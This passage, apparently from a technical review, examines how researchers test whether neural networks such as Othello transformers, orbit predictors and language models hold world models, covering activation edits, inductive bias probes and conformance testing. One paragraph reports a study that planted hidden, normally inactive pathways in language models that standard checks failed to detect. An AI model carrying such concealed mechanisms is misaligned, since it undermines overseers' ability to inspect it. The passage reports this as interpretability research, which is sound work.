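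Even a successful edit lasted only one step. In a smaller set of 32 cases, the index fell from +0.61 for the first predicted picture to −0.63 for the next, because the transformer processed the original pictures again. Edits lasted longer when the researchers also used the inverse map to change the earlier pictures to match the new position.

### What a failed edit shows

Given these results, a failed edit is weak evidence that a network does not use a state. The edit may come after the network has used the state, or another layer may restore the old value. The probe's direction may work for reading the state but not for changing it, or the method may be too crude, as the first inverse map was in Othello with adjacent placement and no flipping. The edit may also require a distinction that the network never needed, as in the checkerboard version.

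Copying activations from another run helps to explain why probe-based edits fail. In Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues gave the network a complete history in which the disc was already on its new path, then copied the resulting vector into the original run. From the middle layers onwards, this gave an index of about +0.9. A single vector at those layers can therefore almost completely determine the prediction, so the probe-based edits there fail because of the values they write, not their location.

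### Boards that no game can reach

Li and colleagues repeated their test on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. The edited network made 0.06 errors on average, compared with 2.59 without an edit. It could not have memorised the legal moves for these boards, because no game in its training data led to them. This is good evidence that the network combines the contents of separate squares according to something like the rules. The evidence that it could handle any arrangement of discs is weaker, because these boards may still consist mostly of lines of discs that appeared in the training games.

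Brodjian and colleagues found much the same in standard Othello, after searching all possible games to determine which edited boards were reachable. The pseudoinverse edit scored +0.79 on reachable boards and +0.84 on unreachable ones. With adjacent placement and flipping, the inverse map scored lower on unreachable boards (+0.61) than on reachable ones (+0.78). In the versions without flipping, changing one disc always gives an unreachable board, since discs never change colour and the number of moves fixes how many each player has. But this alone does not explain why the edits failed, because the inverse map fitted to move 20 succeeded on such boards when placement was adjacent.

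### Edits that create new behaviour

A successful edit can mislead if it produces the expected answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common editing methods often push activations outside their normal range, and gives a small example. A network has three units and answers "A" if their total output is above zero. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no ordinary input activates the third. Adding the average difference between A and B inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations for a B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), leaves the first two units at zero but raises the third to 0.5, so the answer becomes "A". Because the edit works through a unit that ordinary inputs never activate, it reveals nothing about how the network normally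 recognises an A.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens in language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then searched for edits that would switch a model's answer between "he" and "she". When the pathways involved individual units leaving their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits got most of their effect from those pathways. Measuring how far an edit moved the activations did not expose the problem, because edits that worked through a planted pathway often stayed closer to normal activations than genuine edits did.

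In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods relied heavily on units outside their normal range. But when the researchers blocked the most obvious directions in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and searched again, about 30% of the edits that changed a verb between singular and plural relied heavily on such units. The check for out-of-range units also almost never detected planted pathways in which every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

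The Othello results are harder to explain in this way. Liu and Chen's tasks have two possible answers, so a hidden pathway only has to favour one of them. An edited Othello network has to produce the full set of legal moves for each of 1,000 boards, and to do this a hidden pathway would itself have to apply many of the rules. The researchers also aimed their edits at a probe's reading rather than at the moves, although they chose the layers and step sizes that gave the best results.

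## Testing what the model learns from new tasks

Editing a network's activations tests whether it uses a state for the task it was trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa and colleagues, tests whether the network also uses that state when it learns new tasks. A few labelled examples never determine the labels of all other inputs, so every learner must favour some functions over others when it extrapolates. These preferences are its inductive bias. If a sequence model has learned the state of a process, its inductive bias should favour functions of that state. Vafa and colleagues call their test of this an inductive bias probe.

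### Labelling the five positions

For a process with finitely many states, the test has five steps:

1. The tester labels every state 0 or 1 at random.
2. The tester picks 100 prefixes and gives each one the label of its state.
3. A copy of the model trains further on these 100 examples, which is called fine-tuning.
4. The tester records the labels that this copy predicts for other prefixes.
5. The tester repeats all this with new random labels, starting from the original model each time, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

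Write m_D(x) for the label that the copy fine-tuned on dataset D gives to prefix x, and φ(x) for the state after x. Two scores summarise the predictions, averaged over datasets and pairs of prefixes:

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB measures whether the model gives the same label to prefixes that reach the same state. D-IB measures whether its labels distinguish different states. The two scores resemble compression and distinction, but they compare newly learned labels instead of continuations.

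There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to label the five positions of the walk. A learner that generalises by position gives R and RRL the same label under all 32, because both end at position 2. It gives R and RR different labels under only 16, because positions 2 and 3 share a label under the rest, so one labelling would not be enough for the test.

The best possible D-IB is therefore 0.5 by the formula. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect, and the simplest way to do this is to use 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB. With that rescaling, and with every pair of positions counting equally, four simple learners would score as follows:

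| How the learner labels a new prefix | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| By its position | 1 | 1 |
| By its legal next moves | 1 | 0.7 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| By tossing a coin | 0 | 1 |

The second learner cannot tell positions 2, 3 and 4 apart, so it gives all three the label that is most common among them. The last row shows that a high D-IB means little without a high R-IB, because random answers also differ between states.

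### Five architectures

Vafa and colleagues ran the test on the same five-position walk and on Othello. They used five kinds of network: a transformer, two recurrent networks (a simple RNN and an LSTM), and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that also updates an internal state token by token. After training on legal sequences, all five always chose a legal move in the walk and did so at least 99% of the time in Othello. As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned untrained networks on the same labels. Each cell gives R-IB, then D-IB:

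| Network | Walk, untrained | Walk, trained | Othello, untrained | Othello, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.99 | 0.63, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.70, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.93 | 0.68, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.69 |

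In the walk, training on sequences raised every network's R-IB, so the networks learned something about position that helped with the new labels. But the scores are low for such an easy task. A random sample of 100 prefixes almost certainly includes all five positions, so the examples determine the correct label for every prefix. If the scores use the simplest rescaling, the trained transformer gave two prefixes at the same position the same label only about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks did well on lines of two or three positions and worse on longer ones, and the transformer was consistently the weakest.

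In Othello, two random games that reach the same board usually contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by recognising reordered moves. To prevent this, the researchers used only the 210 ten-move openings that lead to one particular board, along with their shorter prefixes. The scores therefore cover a narrow set of very similar boards. A network that preferred simple functions of the board would often give similar boards the same label, which lowers D-IB. R-IB is more informative here because any function of the board, however simple, would score 1. The transformer's R-IB was about 0.7 with or without training on Othello.

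### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks do not extrapolate by state, Vafa and colleagues suggest, they may extrapolate by groups of states that allow the same next moves, as the second learner above does with positions 2, 3 and 4. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

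To measure this, the researchers split D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of different states with the same legal next moves and one for pairs with different legal next moves. A network that grouped states purely by legal moves would score 0 on the first and, in the walk, 1 on the second. The trained networks scored:

| Network | Walk, same moves | Walk, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
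|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The gap is in the predicted direction every time, and the researchers report that it is statistically significant for every network. But the scores for states with the same moves are far from 0, so the grouping is at most a tendency. In the walk, the gap also has a simpler possible explanation. Positions 2, 3 and 4 are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs, so a network that confused neighbouring positions would produce a similar gap.

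Better evidence comes from how Othello networks train. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, compared squares that affect the legal next moves with squares that do not. Linear probes read the relevant squares more accurately, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The researchers then divided each training update into three parts and estimated how much each part helped the network to represent a square:

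- Direct learning comes from predicting the very next move. It helped with relevant squares, but its effect on irrelevant ones was indistinguishable from zero.
- Pre-caching comes from predicting later moves, for which the network can look back at what it computed earlier. It helped with irrelevant squares.
- Circuit sharing arises because the network uses the same weights at every point in the game. A square that is irrelevant now would be relevant in other positions, so the network learns to track it anyway. This helped with both kinds of square.

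The network therefore also learns the state of squares that don't affect the next move, but less reliably. This fits a bias towards legal next moves, but not the stronger claim that the network has recovered only as much of the board as it needs to list those moves.

### An oracle for continuous states

A planet's state consists of continuous quantities, so two prefixes almost never lead to exactly the same state. The general version of the test asks instead whether the model's predictions are more alike for prefixes with more similar states. For two inputs x and x′, Vafa and colleagues define the extrapolative predictability

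Î(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ ℓ( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ],

where E_D is the average over datasets, ℓ is a measure of error, and h is a function that tries to predict the output for x′ from the output for x. In the orbit experiment, h simply leaves its input unchanged and ℓ is the squared error. Î is then the average squared difference between the two predictions, with a minus sign so that higher values mean more similar predictions.

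To decide how similar the predictions should be, the researchers use an oracle. This is a simple learner that receives the true state and picks, from a set of allowed functions, the one that best fits the same examples. Its own predictions give a value I\*(x, x′) for each pair. The model's inductive bias is then

IB(a, b) = the average of Î(x, x′) over pairs with a ≤ I\*(x, x′) ≤ b.

If the model extrapolates as the oracle does, a plot of these averages against the oracle's values follows the diagonal. The result depends on which functions the tester allows, because these functions define which extrapolations count as natural.

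### Predicting orbits and forces

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They recorded the planets' positions either every week or every six months, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, with one token per bin. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

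The researchers then created 100 datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state (the positions, velocities and masses). The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states, and their predictions often differed when the states were very similar.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. Newton's law gives its size as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied the correct force vectors at 1% of the points, scaled so that the largest in each orbit had length one. The predictions for the other points were poor. An oracle that copied the forces from the two most similar known states predicted them well.

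A larger test on about 10,000 systems used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the predicted forces. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law in all five samples, but the network's gave five different formulas, including F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) and F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), the second of which does not depend on distance.

The result shows that no simple law describes the network's predictions. Vafa and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and a search that finds no good formula may well return a different bad one each time.

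The oracle also had an advantage because it received each planet's mass directly, while the network could not have worked out the mass from the positions. These planets are so much lighter than their stars that a planet's mass barely affects its orbit, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. The researchers reduced this problem in the larger test by supplying two correct forces from each test orbit, which is enough to determine the product of the masses. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Its predictions were still poor, and the best formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance. The scaled force vectors for our solar system depend only on the planet's position relative to the sun, so missing masses cannot explain the network's failure on them.

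### From a weak bias to no world model

To conclude from these results that a network has no world model, one has to accept three premises besides the scores themselves:

- A network that had learned the state would use it to extrapolate from a few examples.
- Fine-tuning shows what the network had already learned, and does not damage or bypass it.
- The state chosen by the tester is one that the original task required.

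The first premise is doubtful even for systems that know the relevant law. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten correct force values, without saying that the values were forces. The models had to predict the remaining values, and mostly did badly. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so their failure shows that they did not recognise where it applied. An orbit network could fail in the same way.

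Fine-tuning is a problem because it changes the weights. *The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) raises this objection and points to work that recovers causal structure from networks whose weights stay frozen. In the Othello tests, the scores changed greatly with the amount of fine-tuning. The trained transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36 with 10 examples, and scores of 0.58 and 0.85 with 500. The network had the same knowledge of Othello at the start of both tests, so neither pair of scores measures that knowledge alone. However, no amount of fine-tuning that the researchers tried gave high values for both measures, so the weak result does not depend on a single choice of how many examples to use.

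Vafa and colleagues have a partial answer, because they define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which includes the way it adapts to new data. By this definition, a network that stops tracking the board during fine-tuning has a weak inductive bias towards the board, regardless of what it represented before. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to adapt the network to new tasks, but it doesn't support conclusions about what the original network represents or uses.

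The random labels may also be an unsuitable task, because one board's label is unrelated to another's, whereas most quantities of interest vary more regularly across boards. The researchers tested three such quantities with larger datasets: which colour has more discs, which half of the board holds more black discs, and whether black has more discs on the edges. Training on Othello helped every architecture with all three. The transformer's accuracy in predicting which colour has more discs rose from 75% to 96%, although its R-IB had not improved. The transformer had therefore learned something useful about the board that the test with random labels did not detect.

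The researchers also report that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these tasks, with correlations for accuracy between 0.48 and 0.96. They summarise the bias as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and give the correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores for all ten networks, trained and untrained, the correlations match the reported sizes to within 0.01 but are negative, meaning that networks with higher ratios did worse. The untrained RNN causes much of this because its almost random answers give it a D-IB of 0.99 and therefore a very large ratio, but the correlations are also negative among the five trained networks. These numbers don't support the claim that the test predicts how well a network will transfer.

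### Kepler's laws or Newton's

The premise about the original task is weakest in the orbit experiment. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity, so one can predict an orbit accurately without calculating any force. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigates what the transformer had learned instead of forces, and what would make it learn them.

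Liu and colleagues first examined the tokens. A network starts with a random vector for each of the 7,000 bins, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the learned vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network cannot reliably calculate distances, let alone forces, from such imprecise coordinates. However, their probe covered only the vectors at the network's input. Later layers may have held more precise positions, as the accuracy of the predictions suggests.

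In experiments on simple waves, using fewer bins improved the map far more than lengthening the vectors did. The researchers also tried giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins, and Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when the network continues from its own predictions. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct these errors. With the best amount of noise, plain numbers gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size.

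Even then, the network did not represent force precisely until the researchers limited how many past positions it could see. In Newtonian mechanics, two positions are enough to predict the next one. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Linear probes gave these values of R²:

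| Positions visible to the network | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Networks that could take more positions as input also predicted the orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training on orbits alone therefore does not favor Newton's method over fitting ellipses. Liu concludes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that several world models can fit the same data equally well, and suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, for which fitting ellipses fails but calculating forces still works.

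This is a strong reply to the claim that a network which predicts orbits should have learned about forces, but a weaker one to the other orbit result, the failure to extrapolate by position, velocity and mass. Kepler's method also uses the planet's position and direction of motion, so a network that had learned the method should have done better on functions of those quantities. The poor map of positions might explain that failure, but nobody has shown that it does.

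The evidence for a Newtonian network also has limits. All the simulated planets orbited a star of the same mass, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position. The equation above implies that this force is nearly a weighted sum of the two visible positions and the predicted one. A linear probe might therefore find the force's two components in any network that predicts accurately from two positions and keeps those positions in its activations, even if the network never calculates the force as a separate step. Liu and colleagues did not edit the force in the network's activations to see whether the predicted orbit changed. They also did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether the network that sees only two positions would extrapolate according to Newton's law when fine-tuned on a few forces.

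## What black-box and white-box access can establish

The tests described so far need different kinds of access to a model. Anyone can collect text from a commercial model, but usually only its developer can read its activations or search its training data. The table lists the kinds of access roughly from most to least common. Its last column refers to the four claims that go by the name "world model": (1) the outputs conform to the rules, (2) the activations encode the state, (3) the model uses the encoded state, and (4) the state carries over to new tasks.

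| Access | What a tester can do with it | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | find illegal outputs and estimate how often they occur; describe a new task in the prompt | 1, and 4 for models that learn from prompts |
| Next-token probabilities | also find legal continuations that the model leaves out, and compare prefixes that reach the same state | 1, including recovery |
| Fine-tuning | supply new labels and see how the model extends them | 4 |
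| Activations | train probes and, if the tester can also change the activations, edit the state | 2, and 3 with editing |
| Weights | do all of the above and trace how the network computes its output | all four |
| Training data | check which prefixes and legal moves the model has seen | none alone, but it affects how to interpret every other test |

Repeated sampling can replace next-token probabilities, but a tester has to sample about 300 times after the same prefix to have a 95% chance of seeing a token with a probability of 0.01. A tester who sees only the top choice learns even less. The top choice of the Othello network trained on random games is almost always legal, but *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games, rose as the games went on and reached 7.1% at move 58.

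Outputs alone cannot settle claims 2 and 3, because two networks can give identical probabilities after every prefix and still store different things. Activations can also help with claim 1. Cao and colleagues measured how far the Othello network's activations moved from one token to the next, and used changes in this distance to detect illegal moves. Their score ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method needs no labelled examples of illegal moves, but it can flag a move only after the next three have been played.

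### Why legal answers cannot prove soundness

Even for claim 1, black-box tests have a basic limit. Suppose a tester queries a model a finite number of times and every answer is legal.

1. A finite set of queries has a longest member. Call its length N tokens.
2. Some possible model answers correctly after every prefix of up to N tokens and breaks a rule after a longer one.
3. The tester would get the same answers from this model as from a perfect one.
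4. The answers therefore cannot show that the tester's model is sound.

*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses this argument to explain why no finite set of tests is enough without further assumptions. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because the faulty model gives the same answers as a correct one and the tester therefore asks both the same queries. However, a single illegal answer disproves soundness.

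The second premise is questionable because there are only finitely many prefixes to check in practice. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, and every transformer has a maximum input length. But there are still far too many prefixes to check them all. The five-position walk alone has about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ legal walks of 40 steps, and a model could go wrong after just one of them.

For many networks, it is reasonable to assume that training would be unlikely to produce a model as contrived as the faulty one, but this is an assumption about inductive bias that the queries do not support. Trained networks have had faults of this kind, such as the chess models that became unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest game in their training data. A tester therefore has to assume something about the model or settle for a weaker conclusion.

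### Limiting the number of states

Engineers have the same problem when they check a communication protocol or a control program against its design, which they call conformance testing. The classic solution is the W-method, which Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, and M. P. Vasilevskii developed independently. Suppose that the true automaton has n states, and that the tester is willing to assume that the model behaves like an automaton with at most n + k states. In the notation of Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, the tests are

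T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W,

where each test joins three pieces:

- a sequence from C, which contains at least one route to every state of the true automaton;
- any sequence of up to k + 1 tokens;
- a suffix from W, which contains enough suffixes to tell every pair of states apart.

For each test, the tester checks whether the string is in the model's generated language. If all the answers are right and the assumption holds, the model is right about every string, whatever its length.

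Chow's proof shows why there are k + 1 tokens in the middle. The answers for C followed directly by W show that the model has at least n states, so it has at most k more. Each token added in front of the suffixes in W distinguishes at least one more state from the others, unless all of them are already distinguished. After k tokens, the tests can distinguish all the model's states. The last token checks that each move leads to the right state.

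In the five-position walk, n is 6, counting the reject state. The access words and test words that L* found can serve as C and W. For k = 0, the tests are then exactly the 120 entries of the table that L* filled in. If a model has at most six states, those answers would prove it correct.

The number of tests grows quickly as more extra states are allowed. In *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, Larrauri and Bloem (2022) give it as at most proportional to n² × |Σ|^(k+1), where |Σ| is the number of tokens, and explain that the exponential part is unavoidable. With three tokens, each extra state roughly triples the number of tests, so ten multiply it by about 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Counting the shorter middle sequences as well, the walk's 120 tests become about 8 million with ten extra states and about 470 billion with 20. With a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens,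 each extra state would multiply the number of tests by 50,000.

The method works well for small designs. Chow applied it by hand to part of a process control system with five states and four inputs. The 48 test sequences exposed a subtle error that simpler methods, such as taking every transition at least once, could have missed. But Chow relied on human judgement to choose the maximum number of states, and in practice assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design.

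Vaandrager and Melse consider a small limit unrealistic, because one additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. The assumption is even harder to defend for a transformer, because the network can compute a different vector for every prefix and nothing in its architecture keeps the number of states close to the true one.

They instead limit how far away the extra states are, rather than their number. They assume that each state of the model is at most k tokens from a state that some sequence in C reaches, and they prove that the W-method's tests already cover this much larger class of models. In the walk, the 8 million tests for k = 10 would therefore also expose faults in some automata with more than 88,000 states. The assumption still excludes faults that appear only after a long sequence, like those of the chess models after move 150.

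### Fixing the test distribution

The other solution is to estimate how often the model fails on prefixes drawn from a fixed distribution, without guaranteeing that it succeeds on every prefix. If the error rate is p, the chance of no errors in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.003. A tester who sees no errors in 1,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.3%. The calculation requires no assumption about the model's states, but stricter limits need many more trials. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million trials without an error.

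The trials must be independent. The 60 moves of an Othello game count as one trial, because a mistake about the board at move 20 could affect every later move. The limit also applies only to the task tested. Yuan and Søgaard's Othello models had error rates below 0.1% when producing one move, but between 2.8% and 6.2% when producing two at a time. Two independent moves at the first rate would give an error rate below 0.2%.

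The result can become worthless if sequences in use are distributed differently from those in the test. If no sequence is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most c × 0.3%. But c can grow quickly with sequence length. If each of 60 moves is up to 10% more likely in use than in the test, c can be as high as 1.1⁶⁰, or about 304, and the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 91%. An opponent who searches for errors changes the distribution much more than this, which is why an opponent that searched for ways to make a chess model play illegal moves nearly always beat it, even though the model rarely broke the rules in ordinary games.

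### Reading the state instead of inferring it

White-box access seems to avoid these limits, because a tester who can read the state does not have to infer it from long continuations. Lee and Yannakakis's *Conformance Testing* describes a close parallel: machines with a "status message", an output that reports the current state without changing it. If the message is reliable and the machine has no more states than its design, the tester only has to try every transition and read the state before and after. For the five positions of the walk, this takes 15 moves, two of them illegal, instead of 120 strings.

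A probe could serve as a status message if it reliably showed the state that determines what the model does next, but most of the chess probes apparently did not. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. In causal abstraction, the formal version of this test, the researcher compares the network with an algorithm that has explicit variables.

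For the walk, the algorithm could have a single variable, the position. The tester runs a network on R, which leads to position 2, and on RRRR, which leads to position 5. The tester then copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds the position from the second run into the first. If the network uses the position as the algorithm does, it should now treat R as an illegal next move.

The position may be spread over many units. The tester therefore first applies a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to the activations h₁ and h₂ of the two runs, then swaps some of the resulting numbers and reverses the function:

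h′ = φ⁻¹( swap( φ(h₁), φ(h₂) ) ).

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Researchers usually restrict φ to linear functions and train it to maximize this accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is trivial. Some map matches any algorithm to any network perfectly, given five premises:

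1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second premise. If every input produces distinct activations, φ can in effect identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select activations that produce that answer. The test then provides no evidence about how the network normally works, because the map itself performs the algorithm.

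The theorem proves only that such a map exists, but the researchers also trained maps that came close. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences that introduce two people and then describe one giving something to the other, where the task is to name the recipient. The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names appear. An eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect accuracy even for networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps were much less accurate for random networks, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training.

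One defence is to test the map on new material. The nonlinear map failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. The objection also applies less to the Othello edits that add a probe's direction than to edits that rely on a trained network, such as the inverse maps.

Restricting the map to linear functions also has a drawback, because it will miss any state that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but admit that they cannot formally justify this preference. A white-box result therefore depends on an assumption about how networks encode information, much as a black-box result depends on one about states or distributions.

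### Othello as a collection of local rules

Even a correct explanation of one part of a network may not hold for other inputs. The most detailed work on the Othello network's weights, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), builds on the discovery of a single neuron in the second layer that follows a very local rule. If the latest move was at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who has just moved. This is only a good guess, because if the move at A4 captured discs along a different line, the discs on B4 and C4 may not have changed colour.

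To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they replaced the activations of well-explained neurons across several layers with their trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons greatly reduced its accuracy.

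They then tested whether particular neurons handle particular patterns. For each playable square, they chose two patterns of discs that make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons whose trees respond to the first. Across all squares except the 12 next to the centre, where the method worked less well, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of positions with the first pattern, compared with 8% of positions with the second. The neurons clearly contribute to recognising the first pattern. But the move kept at least 10% of its probability in about two thirds of the positions with that pattern, so the network must have other ways to recognise that the move is legal. Singh and colleagues also point to circuits that track changes of colour across moves and do not fit this kind of rule.

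One interpretation is that the network has learned a large collection of local heuristics instead of the rules of Othello. This differs from learning the rules only if the collection is inexact. The rule for placing a disc is equivalent to a list of 960 patterns on an ordinary board, one for each combination of playable square, direction and length of trapped line. A network that tracked the board correctly and had an accurate detector for each pattern would allow exactly the legal moves in every game. It would therefore meet the definition of recovery, even if it lacked the general principle that makes the rule easy to apply to a 10-by-10 board.

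Tracking the colours is the harder case, because rules like the one for A4 are sometimes wrong. Many approximate rules could correct one another in ordinary games and still fail together on a few unusual boards. A network that relied on them would not have recovered the rules of the game, even if its error rate were tiny. The higher probability of illegal moves late in the game fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence, because late boards depend on more flips and could be harder for any method.

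Finding approximate rules in a model does not show that its whole computation is approximate. An eight-layer transformer has too few layers to update the board one move at a time through a 60-move game, as a person would. It has to combine information from many moves in parallel, and a sensible way to do this is to form rough estimates in early layers and correct them in later ones.

A tester with access to the weights could use the local rules to choose the queries. The decision trees show which patterns each neuron responds to, so the tester could search for legal games in which several rules give the wrong colour for the same disc, and then check the network's moves. An illegal move would prove that the collection of rules is not exact. Legal moves in all of these games would be better evidence that it is exact than the same number in random games, but not proof.

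## Large language models and environments without a full rulebook

A tester can look up the rules of Othello or a street map of Manhattan, but there is no such reference for the process behind ordinary text, which depends on everything people write about and their reasons for writing. Large language models also differ from networks trained on games. One model can continue both chess games and recipes, so the prompt has to determine which process it should follow. The model can also write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

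### What ordinary text changes

Suppose a prefix contains the first moves of a chess game. The text might continue with a legal move, but also with a comment on the last move or a typing error. If k stands for the process that produces the text, an ideal predictor averages over the possibilities:

P(next | prefix) = Σₖ P(k | prefix) × P(next | prefix, k).

A language model can assign substantial probability to a token that the rules of chess forbid even if it has recovered those rules perfectly. The definition of recovery applies only once the prompt has made clear which rules to follow, and a model that fails may have misinterpreted the prompt rather than tracked the state incorrectly.

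Text also leaves much of the world out. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if they give the same next-token probabilities after any preceding text. A model could not learn to tell such states apart, however much text it trained on. As with causal states, a model can also reach the lowest possible loss while merging states that its training contexts never separate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes what models learn from human text as "partly inconsistent sketches" of the world, because people write only about what they find worth describing.

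When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it can record the state in its text and read it back, so it may answer correctly without ever holding the whole state in its activations. The probability of an answer is then an average over every chain of reasoning the model might write, and there are far too many chains to compute it exactly. Testers usually generate one chain per question, so any mistake in that chain can affect the answer.

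### Seating puzzles

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues adapted their compression and distinction tests to language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of arrangements that fit the statements so far, and a new statement is valid if it fits at least one of them. For example, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because each leaves only the arrangements BAC and CAB. After either statement, "B is in seat 1" is valid and "C is in seat 2" is not.

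The researchers did not have the models' token probabilities, so they asked whether each statement was valid and let the model reason first. For each of 100 states, they wrote two sets of statements that lead to it and tried five continuations after both. A model failed on a state if it accepted any continuation after one set but not after the other. They also gave the models puzzles whose statements left only one arrangement. Results for six of the eight models were:

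| Model | Complete puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

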